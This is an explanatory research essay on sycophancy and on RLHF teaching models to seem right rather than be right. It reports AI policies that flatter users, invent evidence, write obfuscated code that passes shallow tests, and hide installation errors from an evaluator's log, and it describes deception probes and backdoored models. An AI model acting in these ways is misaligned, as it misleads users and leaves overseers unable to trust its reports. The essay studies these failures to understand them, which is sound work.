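*FIGS* (2026) shows the problem with treating such a score as a measure of bias. It tested cold replies written to avoid, as far as possible, the behaviors ELEPHANT counts. The replies passed ELEPHANT, but most failed a separate test of whether they gave the user a suitable amount of validation. Measures of sycophancy can also contradict each other. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini ranked as the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT and the most sycophantic on SycEval, which records whether a model abandons its answer when a user objects.

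A better design holds the facts fixed and changes who is asking. A newer part of ELEPHANT gives the model the same dispute from each side. If the model assures both parties they did nothing wrong, it is siding with whoever is asking, and the test can show this without anyone deciding who was at fault. *BASIL* (2025) applies a similar idea to beliefs. A user's opinion can be evidence, so a model that moves towards it may be reasoning well. *BASIL* therefore compares how far a model shifts when the user holds the opinion with how far it shifts when a third party does. Any extra shift for the user looks like deference, unless the user is likely to know more than the third party.

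Both of these designs test models. Researchers could test approval in an equivalent way by showing both parties in a dispute the same verdict and comparing their ratings. They have begun to test reward models in a related way, with counterfactual pairs that differ in a single feature such as flattery.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT was an unplanned test of user approval. The company began releasing the new version of its GPT-4o model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

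The update included a new reward signal based on users' clicks, changes to memory, and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI thought the clicks had probably amplified the shift towards agreeable answers, but its first statement describes such clicks as one of the usual ways to shape a model. Neither that statement nor the fuller account that followed compares versions trained with and without the new signal, so it is unclear how much of the problem the signal caused.

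Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy, and no test required for release measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' favourable response and released the update.

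The A/B test was a poor check on sycophancy because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a model that had learned to win quick approval would do well on all of these. The expert testers' unease came closer to a careful judgement. OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good.

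### Other sources of agreement

Human approval is probably not the main source of sycophancy in every model. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They ran three tests of sycophancy on three families of small models, using the copies that developers had released from each stage of training.

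On average, the models were about as sycophantic after learning to imitate sample answers as they were at the end of training. Training on preferences, which came next, raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five.

These results weaken the case that approval causes all the sycophancy in a finished model, but it may still cause some. Sharma and colleagues argue that if a reward model strongly penalised sycophancy, training should remove it, but most of it remained in Yang and colleagues' models. The sample answers could also carry the effects of earlier approval. OpenAI uses sample answers written by people or by existing models, and an existing model may have learned to flatter from its own evaluators. The models in the three families had at most eight billion parameters, and their preference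 data may differ greatly from the clicks a company collects from its users.

Feedback from AI judges can reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. Some of the instructions favoured answers that "validate their views", although the request had not mentioned sycophancy. The researchers trained a small model with each set of instructions, and also with opposite instructions that played the value down. Models trained with the original instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained with the opposite instructions. The difference is small, especially as the researchers had picked values likely to produce one.

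### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 finished models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2026. They wrote 3,298 messages that invited unwarranted agreement and counted how often each model failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged. The failure rate ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models, so sycophancy at the level of the worst models is avoidable. The average rate was 34% when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% when the user welcomed it.

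In Meta's test, every model became more sycophantic when a one-paragraph profile of the user was placed just before the message. The rate of sycophancy rose by seven percentage points on average, with an increase of only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus but 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, an older model. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The profiles were synthetic, so real ones may have a different effect. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general increase.

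None of the claims in these messages was labeled "valid", so a model that objected to everything would have scored very well. A low rate therefore does not show that a model agrees with users when they are right.

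## Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

It can, although nobody seems to have measured how often ordinary training does so. In the best-known experiment, evaluators accepted wrong answers much more often after RLHF, but the policy was hardly more accurate. A later re-examination found a serious problem with the reading-comprehension half. The reward model had never seen the stories that the questions were about, and the policy had seen only their opening paragraphs. In a rerun that gave both the full stories and also used a newer model and new prompts, RLHF made the policy more accurate.

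### Two tasks and three rewards

Wen and colleagues chose tasks with known right answers so they could compare approval with correctness. For the reading task, they took questions from Pang and colleagues' QuALITY test and kept two options for each, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked an option and wrote an argument for it. For the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from the APPS collection, and the program had to pass the problem's full test suite.

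Both policies were small, with about seven billion parameters. The researchers first taught them to imitate sample answers, then trained them by reinforcement learning on one of three rewards:

- a task-specific reward for reading, from a reward model fitted to 8,525 human judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions
- a general reward for reading, from a reward model fitted to 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena
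- a reward for code, which went to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem

People then judged answers that the policies gave before and after training, on 250 questions per task. The 35 reading evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes to read the question, the argument and as much of the passage as they could. The ten programming evaluators were students with Python experience, and they had ten minutes to inspect a program and run it on their own tests. The evaluators didn't know which version of the policy had produced an answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

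These evaluators were probably harder to fool than typical annotators. The researchers hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, then dropped those who did badly in a trial round, including some who always agreed with the model's arguments.

### Higher approval without higher accuracy

Evaluators used a five-step scale from 0% to 100% to rate how likely each answer was to be right, and a rating above 50% counted as approval. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but approval rose in all of them.

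| Setting | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Code | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so each comparison is between two wrong answers to the same question. Each setting had roughly a hundred such questions, which gives each rate a standard error of about five percentage points. Increases of 18 to 24 points are therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

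With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance. Right answers may also have become less convincing. About half of the policy's answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in the approval of wrong answers alone would have raised total approval by about 12 points. Total approval rose by only six, which suggests that evaluators approved fewer of the right answers.

After the model was trained, evaluators on the reading task more often marked a wrong answer as right with 100% confidence. On the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because evaluators knew that solutions to hard programming problems tend to have hidden bugs. The payment scheme discouraged people from answering "unsure", so these figures are not reliable measures of what they believed.

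### Effort, outliers and a control run

Less effort does not seem to explain why the programming evaluators did worse on the trained policy's answers. They spent slightly longer judging them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes in both cases, so we can't tell from their times whether their effort differed.

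The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and nine in ten for code, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people either.

In a control run, Wen and colleagues trained on R*, which rewarded only right options and fully correct programs. Correctness improved, while approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than in the main experiment. So reinforcement learning made wrong answers much more convincing only when wrong answers could earn a reward.

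The control has a weakness on the reading task, where R* did not reward the policy for writing a good argument. Evaluators often marked the policy's answers "unsure", and they may have rejected wrong answers because all the arguments were poor, rather than because they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The programming result is clearer because evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

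### How the wrong answers changed

The reading policy invented evidence both before and after training. Its inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the chosen option before training, but afterwards they looked like real support. For a question about open-access journals, the trained policy made up a passage full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The policy also picked real extracts from the source passage that seemed to support a wrong option, which could mislead even an evaluator who checked them.

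The trained policy's arguments also became more consistent. The untrained policy sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. Si and colleagues' evaluators had also relied on contradictions to reject wrong explanations, so training seems to have removed one of the few clues available to people who don't know the facts.

Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. After training, some passed all three to five tests the evaluator ran but failed most of the full suite. The trained model also wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. It made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

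In one pair of wrong programs, the untrained policy's program passed 58.3% of the full test suite and the trained policy's passed 26.8%. The evaluator easily found the bug in the better program because its structure was clear. The worse program was hard to read, so the evaluator relied on tests, and the program passed all of those.

### A failed lie detector

If a model's internal activity showed when its answer was wrong, evaluators would not have to rely on how the answer reads. Researchers at Anthropic had already built a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, to catch a model that many of them had trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. The probe scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues adapted it and tried many settings, but it did little better than guessing on the model they had trained. They concluded that a detector that works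 on deliberately trained deception may fail on misleading behaviour that arises by accident.

The policy may have had no internal representation of its answers being wrong, which would leave little for a probe to detect. Or the probe may have been trained on unsuitable examples. The original method used only two, a "yes" and a "no" answering the question of whether the model was a helpful AI.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how much a probe's training examples can matter. A probe that learns only from situations in which a model is supposed to answer truthfully cannot distinguish "this is true" from "this is the answer the task calls for". Such probes scored near zero when the task called for a false answer. Probes that had also learned from tasks calling for false answers scored perfectly, even on a policy that had learned from rewards to answer falsely. The failed probe is therefore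 weak evidence that accidental deception is undetectable.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally wanted to build on the experiment. They reran the reading task with the general reward, using the published code, and also found that reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original team's released starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases. A policy that picks the same letter whatever the question can raise its reward only by arguing better for that letter.

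A possible reason is that the code cut the policy's input to 482 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is perhaps 360 words, while stories in QuALITY average about 5,000 tokens. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the training examples no longer did.

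The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story, so it could not check quotations or find out which option the story supported. The human judgements behind the task-specific reward came from an earlier study whose judges had not read the stories either. But those judges had help that the reward model lacked, such as a tool that verified quotations and, in some versions, a debate between two sides.

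An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the story, so Chandna and colleagues are not quite right to say that the paper mentions neither restriction. But a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand, because the table also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, although the policy saw part of it.

### Retraining with the full text

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts. They also rewrote the prompts to make the policy reason before choosing an option and to instruct the reward model to judge whether the argument was correct. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

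Some of this gain may have come from the model learning to use abilities it already had. The starting policy did no better than chance even with the full story, which the researchers attributed to their limited preparatory training. Still, a reward model fitted to general human preferences was good enough to make the policy much more accurate when both models could see the evidence.

To isolate the effect of the missing text, the researchers cut the stories again but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the policy needed the full stories to learn much. But the reward hacking did not return, which conflicts with their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for it. The newer model or the new prompts must also have made a difference, and the researchers did not test the two separately.

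The new prompts are a plausible cause. They instructed the reward model to accept only quotations that a checker had matched to the story, and told the policy that it would be penalized for any others. Invented quotations were one of the original policy's main ways to persuade, so this rule could have greatly reduced the reward for them, even when the reward model had no access to the story.

The result also depends on what counts as reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues looked for runs in which reward rose while accuracy fell. In the original human study, approval rose while accuracy stayed roughly level, and their test would not detect reward hacking in a run with that pattern. They had no human evaluators, so they could not tell whether wrong answers became more convincing in any of their runs.

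They covered only one of the three settings because a single run occupied eight high-end processors for about three days, and they could not afford many. They expect the task-specific reward to have the same faults, which seems likely because its reward model never saw the stories either. They also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. But they object that the experiment shows little about how strong the incentive is in standard training on annotators' judgements.

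### The programming result

The re-examination weakens the programming result less. The policy's input limit cut off the ends of about a third of the problem descriptions, and its output was limited to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the output limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. They did not retrain the policy without these limits, but said they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect.

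The code reward also contained real information about quality, because a program that fails a simple test is certainly wrong. But the checking stopped too early, and evaluators made much the same mistake. Because evaluators could run the programs, missing evidence was less of a problem for them than for the reading policy's reward model.

Incomplete tests are still a problem in current training data, though usually a less severe one than a reward based on two easy tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 2.3% of the rewarded attempts it sampled from a recent Nvidia collection were wrong fixes. In another collection, it found 290 wrong fixes that its new tests could catch. Language models were unreliable at repairing the test suites, since 61.9% of the tests they wrote rejected the correct solution.

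### Does a blind judge resemble a hurried one?

The original team replied that the restrictions were part of the design. They wanted to imitate flawed supervision, and a person with a few minutes cannot check a long article for every answer. They had not told the policy to deceive anyone, shown it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it, so they still regarded the behaviour as unintended. They also argued that cutting long inputs short is common in popular training software, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts.

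The point about hurried judges has some merit. Evaluators often approve reports without opening the sources, or judge an AI assistant's work by the assistant's own summary. For those tasks, a reward model given only the argument may imitate evaluators reasonably well.

However, people in Parrish and colleagues' study usually chose the right option, even when the wrong one was tempting and they had only 90 seconds with the passage. A reward model that imitated them would still favour right answers to some extent. The comparison with hurried judges also cannot justify hiding most of the story from the policy, which is supposed to have more information than the judge. A human expert who misleads a hurried judge has usually at least read the text.

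The control run complicates this last point, because training on R* improved correctness on the reading task. If that run used the same shortened stories, the policy could still learn something about answering correctly from them, perhaps because the answer options contained clues. In that case, the reward model's missing information did more harm than the policy's, since a better reward helped even a policy that had very little of the story.

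### What a blind reward can teach

The dispute fits the split of approval into quality (q) and persuasion (b). A reward model without access to the story gives an argument the same score whether or not the story supports it. Its score contains almost no q apart from clues in the wording of the options, so training can raise only b.

Suppose a policy's answers are right half the time and convincing half the time, independently of each other. Let the reward give one point for being convincing and, if it can detect quality, another for being right. With β = 3, the ideal solution multiplies an answer's probability by e³, or about 20, for each point it earns. These are the results:

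| | Right answers | Wrong and convincing answers | Share of wrong answers that are convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Reward detects only persuasiveness | 50% | 48% | 95% |
| Reward detects both | 95% | 5% | 95% |

The middle row resembles the original reading experiment, in which accuracy stayed near 50% while evaluators accepted many more wrong answers. The bottom row is closer to the retrained version. It assumes that the policy also has access to the evidence, because rewarding correct answers helps little if the policy cannot identify the right option.

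The last column is the same in both trained cases. A reward that detects quality makes wrong answers rarer, but the rest are just as convincing as with a blind reward. Training can therefore make a policy more accurate overall and still make its mistakes harder to spot. Chandna and colleagues found that accuracy reached 72%, but they did not measure how convincing the wrong answers were. A higher false positive rate would matter less for a policy that is seldom wrong, but it would still matter to a user who relies on a wrong answer.

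### Later experiments with AI judges

Nobody appears to have repeated the human study with a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest successor, Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), replaces the human evaluators with AI judges. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems. Each model wrote several answers to each problem, judged them itself without a reference answer, and then learned to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

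After two rounds, the four-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. That share also rose for judges that had played no part in the training, from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen judge. Even when three judges from different developers all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's scores did not become inflated, which matches the control run in the human study.

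Zhou had deliberately made the policy bad at the task by preventing it from reasoning before it answered. This resembles the shortened stories, since in both cases the policy had few ways to earn its reward honestly. A simple formula shows why that matters:

judge's pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR

FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, so a policy that is nearly always right can't look much better than it is. When the policy could reason, it was 84% accurate before training, and the gap after training was only nine percentage points. But the judge still accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers.

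The judge could have caught most of these mistakes. It still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer itself, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the policy's. Swaroop and colleagues found that people under time pressure also relied less on an AI's advice if they made their own choice first. Answering first works only if the judge can solve the problem. In a programming test, a weaker judge did worse when it had to commit to its own solution.

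Even a flawed reward does not always have this effect. Zhou repeated the training five times with a Gemma model, and its wrong answers became more convincing in only three of the runs.

A plain explanation can mislead a judge about as much as a deliberately persuasive one. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), which tested 14 AI judges on wrong answers, a plain explanation lowered the rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points and a deliberately persuasive one by 12.5. In the human study reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants also accepted more answers as correct when they saw the AI's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Their approvals were least often mistaken when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer. A model that learns to explain itself more fluently may therefore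 become more misleading even if it is no more likely to deceive deliberately.

### Training for persuasion alone

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed quality from the reward. They had small Qwen3 models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince an AI juror. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted.

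After 100 training steps against a sceptical juror, the prosecutor invented more than six claims per trial, compared with about one before training. It also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, two tasks it had not trained on. Training against a juror who started out neutral led to less fabrication than training against a sceptical one, so evaluators who are harder to convince may provoke more invention if they cannot check the claims. The same AI model served as juror and counted the fabrications, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

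Wei and colleagues also asked the prosecutor whether its invented claims were true. During training, the model became worse at recognising its inventions, even though they became easier to recognise. Some of the increase in fabrication was therefore confusion, not deliberate deception. Logical appeals were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, so honest persuasion could earn rewards. However, the reward did not distinguish it from invention. The most effective remedy combined examples of honest argument, instructions about acceptable methods and a penalty for dishonest ones. Training the model to detect fabrications did not, on its own, reliably help.

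Results with real people are similar. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also reduced factual accuracy. Some of the models were trained specifically to persuade, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied a reward closer to the usual one and found that RLHF increased both top satisfaction ratings and misleading language.

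Judges' mistakes don't always teach a policy a general way to mislead. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions from memory or say that they did not know. When an AI judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question only. Rejecting right answers had wider effects. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the policy then refused to answer 98% of new such questions. It still gave 94% of the capitals correctly when it was not allowed to say "I don't know". Short factual answers leave little room for persuasion, whereas the policies in the reading experiment could improve a whole argument.

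## Can approvals alone show which part is quality?

Approvals alone cannot show which part of an answer's score is quality. They reveal only the total, and infinitely many combinations of quality and persuasiveness add up to the same total. A developer who wants to train on quality alone needs information that the approvals do not contain, such as a standard of correctness or knowledge of what evaluators believed when they judged. With the right information, the developer can sometimes separate the two exactly.

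### Moving credit between the parts

The opening section wrote the score behind an approval as r = q + b, where q is quality and b is persuasion. Now take any function c that gives each answer a number, and move that amount from persuasion to quality:

q′ = q + c and b′ = b − c

The new parts still add up to r, and approvals depend only on the totals. The pair (q′, b′) therefore predicts the same approvals as (q, b) for every possible comparison. Nothing restricts c, which can be large for one answer and negative for the next.

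The table shows four ways to split the scores of the three code answers from the opening example. Each cell gives quality plus persuasion.

| Answer | r | Original | All quality (c = b) | All persuasion (c = −q) | Reversed (c = −2q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and right | 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 1 | −1 + 2 |
| Polished and wrong | 1.2 | 0 + 1.2 | 1.2 + 0 | 0 + 1.2 | 0 + 1.2 |
| Polished and right | 2.2 | 1 + 1.2 | 2.2 + 0 | 0 + 2.2 | −1 + 3.2 |

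All four splits predict the same approvals, including the 55% preference for the polished wrong answer over the plain right one. But training on the quality part alone would have different effects under each split. The original split rewards both right answers equally. The "all quality" split rewards the polished wrong answer more than the plain right one, and ordinary RLHF in effect adopts this split because it treats all of r as the goal. The "all persuasion" split rewards no answer more than another, and the reversed split rewards the wrong answer.

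Collecting more approvals does not separate quality from persuasiveness. Unlimited comparisons among n answers would determine the n − 1 gaps between their totals, but splitting each total into quality and persuasiveness involves 2n unknowns. Each new answer adds one total and two more unknowns. A second group of evaluators doesn't help either. Suppose both groups value quality in the same way but respond to persuasion differently, with components b₁ and b₂. Their approvals reveal the difference b₁ − b₂, up to a constant, but the same amount c can still be moved from both components into quality without changing either group's approvals.

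This freedom is more serious than the scores' lack of a natural zero. The missing zero doesn't affect any ranking, but adding c to the quality part can change which answer comes first.

### Goals and decision procedures

A similar problem arises in inferring what people want from how they behave. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person using a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function is how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner is the procedure that turns those values into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

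Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly how a person would act in every situation. Even then, any reward function is consistent with the person's behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner (a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour) that ignores the reward function and simply produces that behaviour. Seeing people act in enough different environments resolves some other ambiguities about their goals, but not this one.

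An assistant that could not rule out any reward function would have no safe way to act. Whatever it did, its loss compared with the best it could have done would be at least half the worst possible loss under some candidate reward function.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They describe three explanations that are absurd but very short. Applied to an evaluator, they would be:

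- The evaluator wants nothing and approves answers by following a fixed rule.
- The evaluator wants exactly what they approve and never makes a mistake.
- The evaluator wants the opposite of what they approve and always gets it wrong.

Any explanation has to generate the behaviour, so even the shortest can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines to that description, so it is close to the minimum length.

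A sensible pair (p, R) also has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour with exactly opposite goals and is only slightly longer. To construct it, let −p be a planner that negates any reward function before applying p. The pair (−p, −R) then behaves the same as (p, R) because the two negations cancel. The last column of the table applies the same construction to approvals. Armstrong and Mindermann also tried measures of simplicity that count a program's running time, and the problem remained.

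The simplest way to split approvals into quality and persuasion is probably to count them as all quality, because that leaves only one function to describe. A developer who chose the simplest split would then conclude that persuasion plays no part in approvals.

### Is the sensible explanation too complicated?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that absurd explanations are simple. They conjecture that the sensible one is more complicated, and give several arguments for this. A sensible explanation has to state the size of each bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and the same person may change their mind. Finally, despite a long search, nobody has found a simple procedure that extracts goals from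 behaviour.

These arguments may fail if the sensible explanation, though complicated, is still the shortest way to generate the behaviour, perhaps because people do have something like goals and a procedure for pursuing them. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, since they are made by adding to the shortest one, and Occam's razor would favour the sensible explanation. The arguments may also rule out too much. A physicist could likewise replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, yet preferring simple explanations seems to work well in physics.

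The comparison with physics is limited because a new experiment can rule out a list of past events, whereas a new approval tests only r, which is the same for every split. The reply does show that choosing the simplest split might work. But the sensible pair is simpler than its mirror image by only a couple of minus signs, which is a small difference to base a model's training on.

### Normative assumptions

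Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about a person's goals or decision procedure that the observer cannot deduce from behaviour. They link this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without a further premise connecting the two.

People judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann think this shows that people already share the assumptions needed to do so. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. They compare such assumptions to labelled examples in machine learning. A few labels can make much unlabelled behaviour interpretable,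 though a full list of the assumptions would be too long to write by hand.

Another reply is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger, and she decides to call. She may want to win money and think she is ahead because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think he is ahead because he seems confident. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could read Alice's reasoning as a computer program, we could see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, as long as the program's variables meant what their names suggest.

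Developers can do something similar by asking evaluators for their reasons or recording which parts of an answer they checked. This evidence is useful, but it is additional to the approvals. Developers also have to assume that the stated reasons were the real ones. That is doubtful for flattery, because Cheng and colleagues' participants mistook it for objectivity.

### An evaluator who sees only the log

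Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator has sensible goals and reasons well, but sees only part of what happened. Under these assumptions, persuasion comes entirely from the evaluator's mistaken beliefs about the hidden part.

Their main example is the assistant from the opening section that hides its error messages. After installing the graphics drivers, it may try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics card for computation. The evaluator sees only a log. An outcome's true value is its return, G. Suppose installing the drivers adds 1 to G, installing CUDA adds 10, a failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more.

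| What happened after the drivers were installed | What the log shows about CUDA | True return G | Apparent return G_obs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Assistant stopped | Nothing | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed openly | Error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed and the error was hidden | Nothing | −5 | −2 |

When the log shows nothing about CUDA, the evaluator has to guess why. Lang and colleagues collect such guesses in a belief matrix, B, with a row for each possible log and a column for each possible course of events. Each entry is the probability the evaluator gives to those events after seeing that log. Here the row for the log that omits CUDA has ½ under "stopped" and ½ under "hidden failure". Multiplying B by the true returns gives the value the evaluator expects for each log, which for this one is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−5) = −2.

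The evaluator then prefers one log to another according to these expected values. Ordinary RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything, so it learns G_obs, the return each course of events appears to have. Here q is G and b is G_obs − G, so a positive b is an overestimation error and a negative b is an underestimation error. The hidden failure has an overestimation error of 3, and an honest stop has an underestimation error of 3.

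Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. An assistant that shows errors has an average true return of ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5, and one that hides them averages 3. But their apparent returns are 3.5 and 4.5, respectively, so RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors. With these numbers, hiding errors has the higher apparent return unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

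After this training, every silent log hides a failure. An evaluator who noticed this would become so suspicious of silent logs that hiding failures would no longer benefit the policy. Lang and colleagues point out that the apparent and true averages would agree if the evaluator knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly. The harm comes from evaluators' outdated beliefs about the policy, so new feedback from evaluators who have learned how the policy now behaves could help.

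### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator who is too suspicious also causes problems. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the drivers and take its return of 1. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, stopping appears to be worth −4.4. Attempting the installation openly has an average return of −2.5, and the evaluator sees that return accurately. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because stopping would look like hiding a failure.

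Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly hour with an adviser describing last week's work in detail. The adviser is better informed, but the meeting is less useful because it leaves no time to plan the next steps.

They prove that these are the only two ways for this kind of training to go wrong. Let J be a policy's average true return, J_obs its average apparent return, and E⁺ and E⁻ its average overestimation and underestimation errors. For any policy,

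J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

If RLHF selects a worse policy over a truly optimal one, the selected policy has a higher J_obs but a lower J. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must then be larger, so its E⁺ is higher, its E⁻ is lower, or both. A higher E⁺ is deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more. A lower E⁻ is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated.

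The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always produce the same log. It also assumes that evaluators calculate expected values correctly and choose accordingly, which real people do not. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect results in practice to be at least as bad. The theorem gives no estimate of the damage, and an evaluator who misjudges many answers may still rank the best policy first.

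### When the evaluator's beliefs are known

If developers know B, they can ask which true returns would have led an evaluator with those beliefs to give the approvals they gave. Lang and colleagues show that the answer is

possible returns = G + G′ + any constant

where G′ is an adjustment that meets two conditions. It must average to zero under each row of B, so that the evaluator's expected values stay the same. It must also be possible to produce it by adding up rewards for the individual states that the assistant passes through. The adjustments that meet both conditions form a subspace called the ambiguity. If the only one is zero, the approvals determine every return up to a harmless constant.

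Knowing B restricts c to the ambiguity, apart from a constant. In the original problem, any function c could move credit between q and b.

Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely. Each is really worth 11, but the approvals would be identical if success were worth 12 when the assistant suppressed errors and 10 when it didn't, because the average is still 11. A developer who inferred 12 and 10 would calculate an average return of 3.5 for hiding errors and 3 for showing them. So training could still teach the assistant to hide its failures, even if the developer knew the evaluator's beliefs perfectly.

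In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the ambiguity is zero. The assistant installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a mathematics package. A failed NumPy installation leaves an error, but a successful one is silent by default, so the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after Python. Suppose the evaluator again thinks both explanations are equally likely, and that the approvals give these scores, with doing nothing set to zero:

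- An attempt to install NumPy without Python, which fails, scores −1.
- Python followed by a failed NumPy installation scores 0.
- Python followed by silence scores 3.5.

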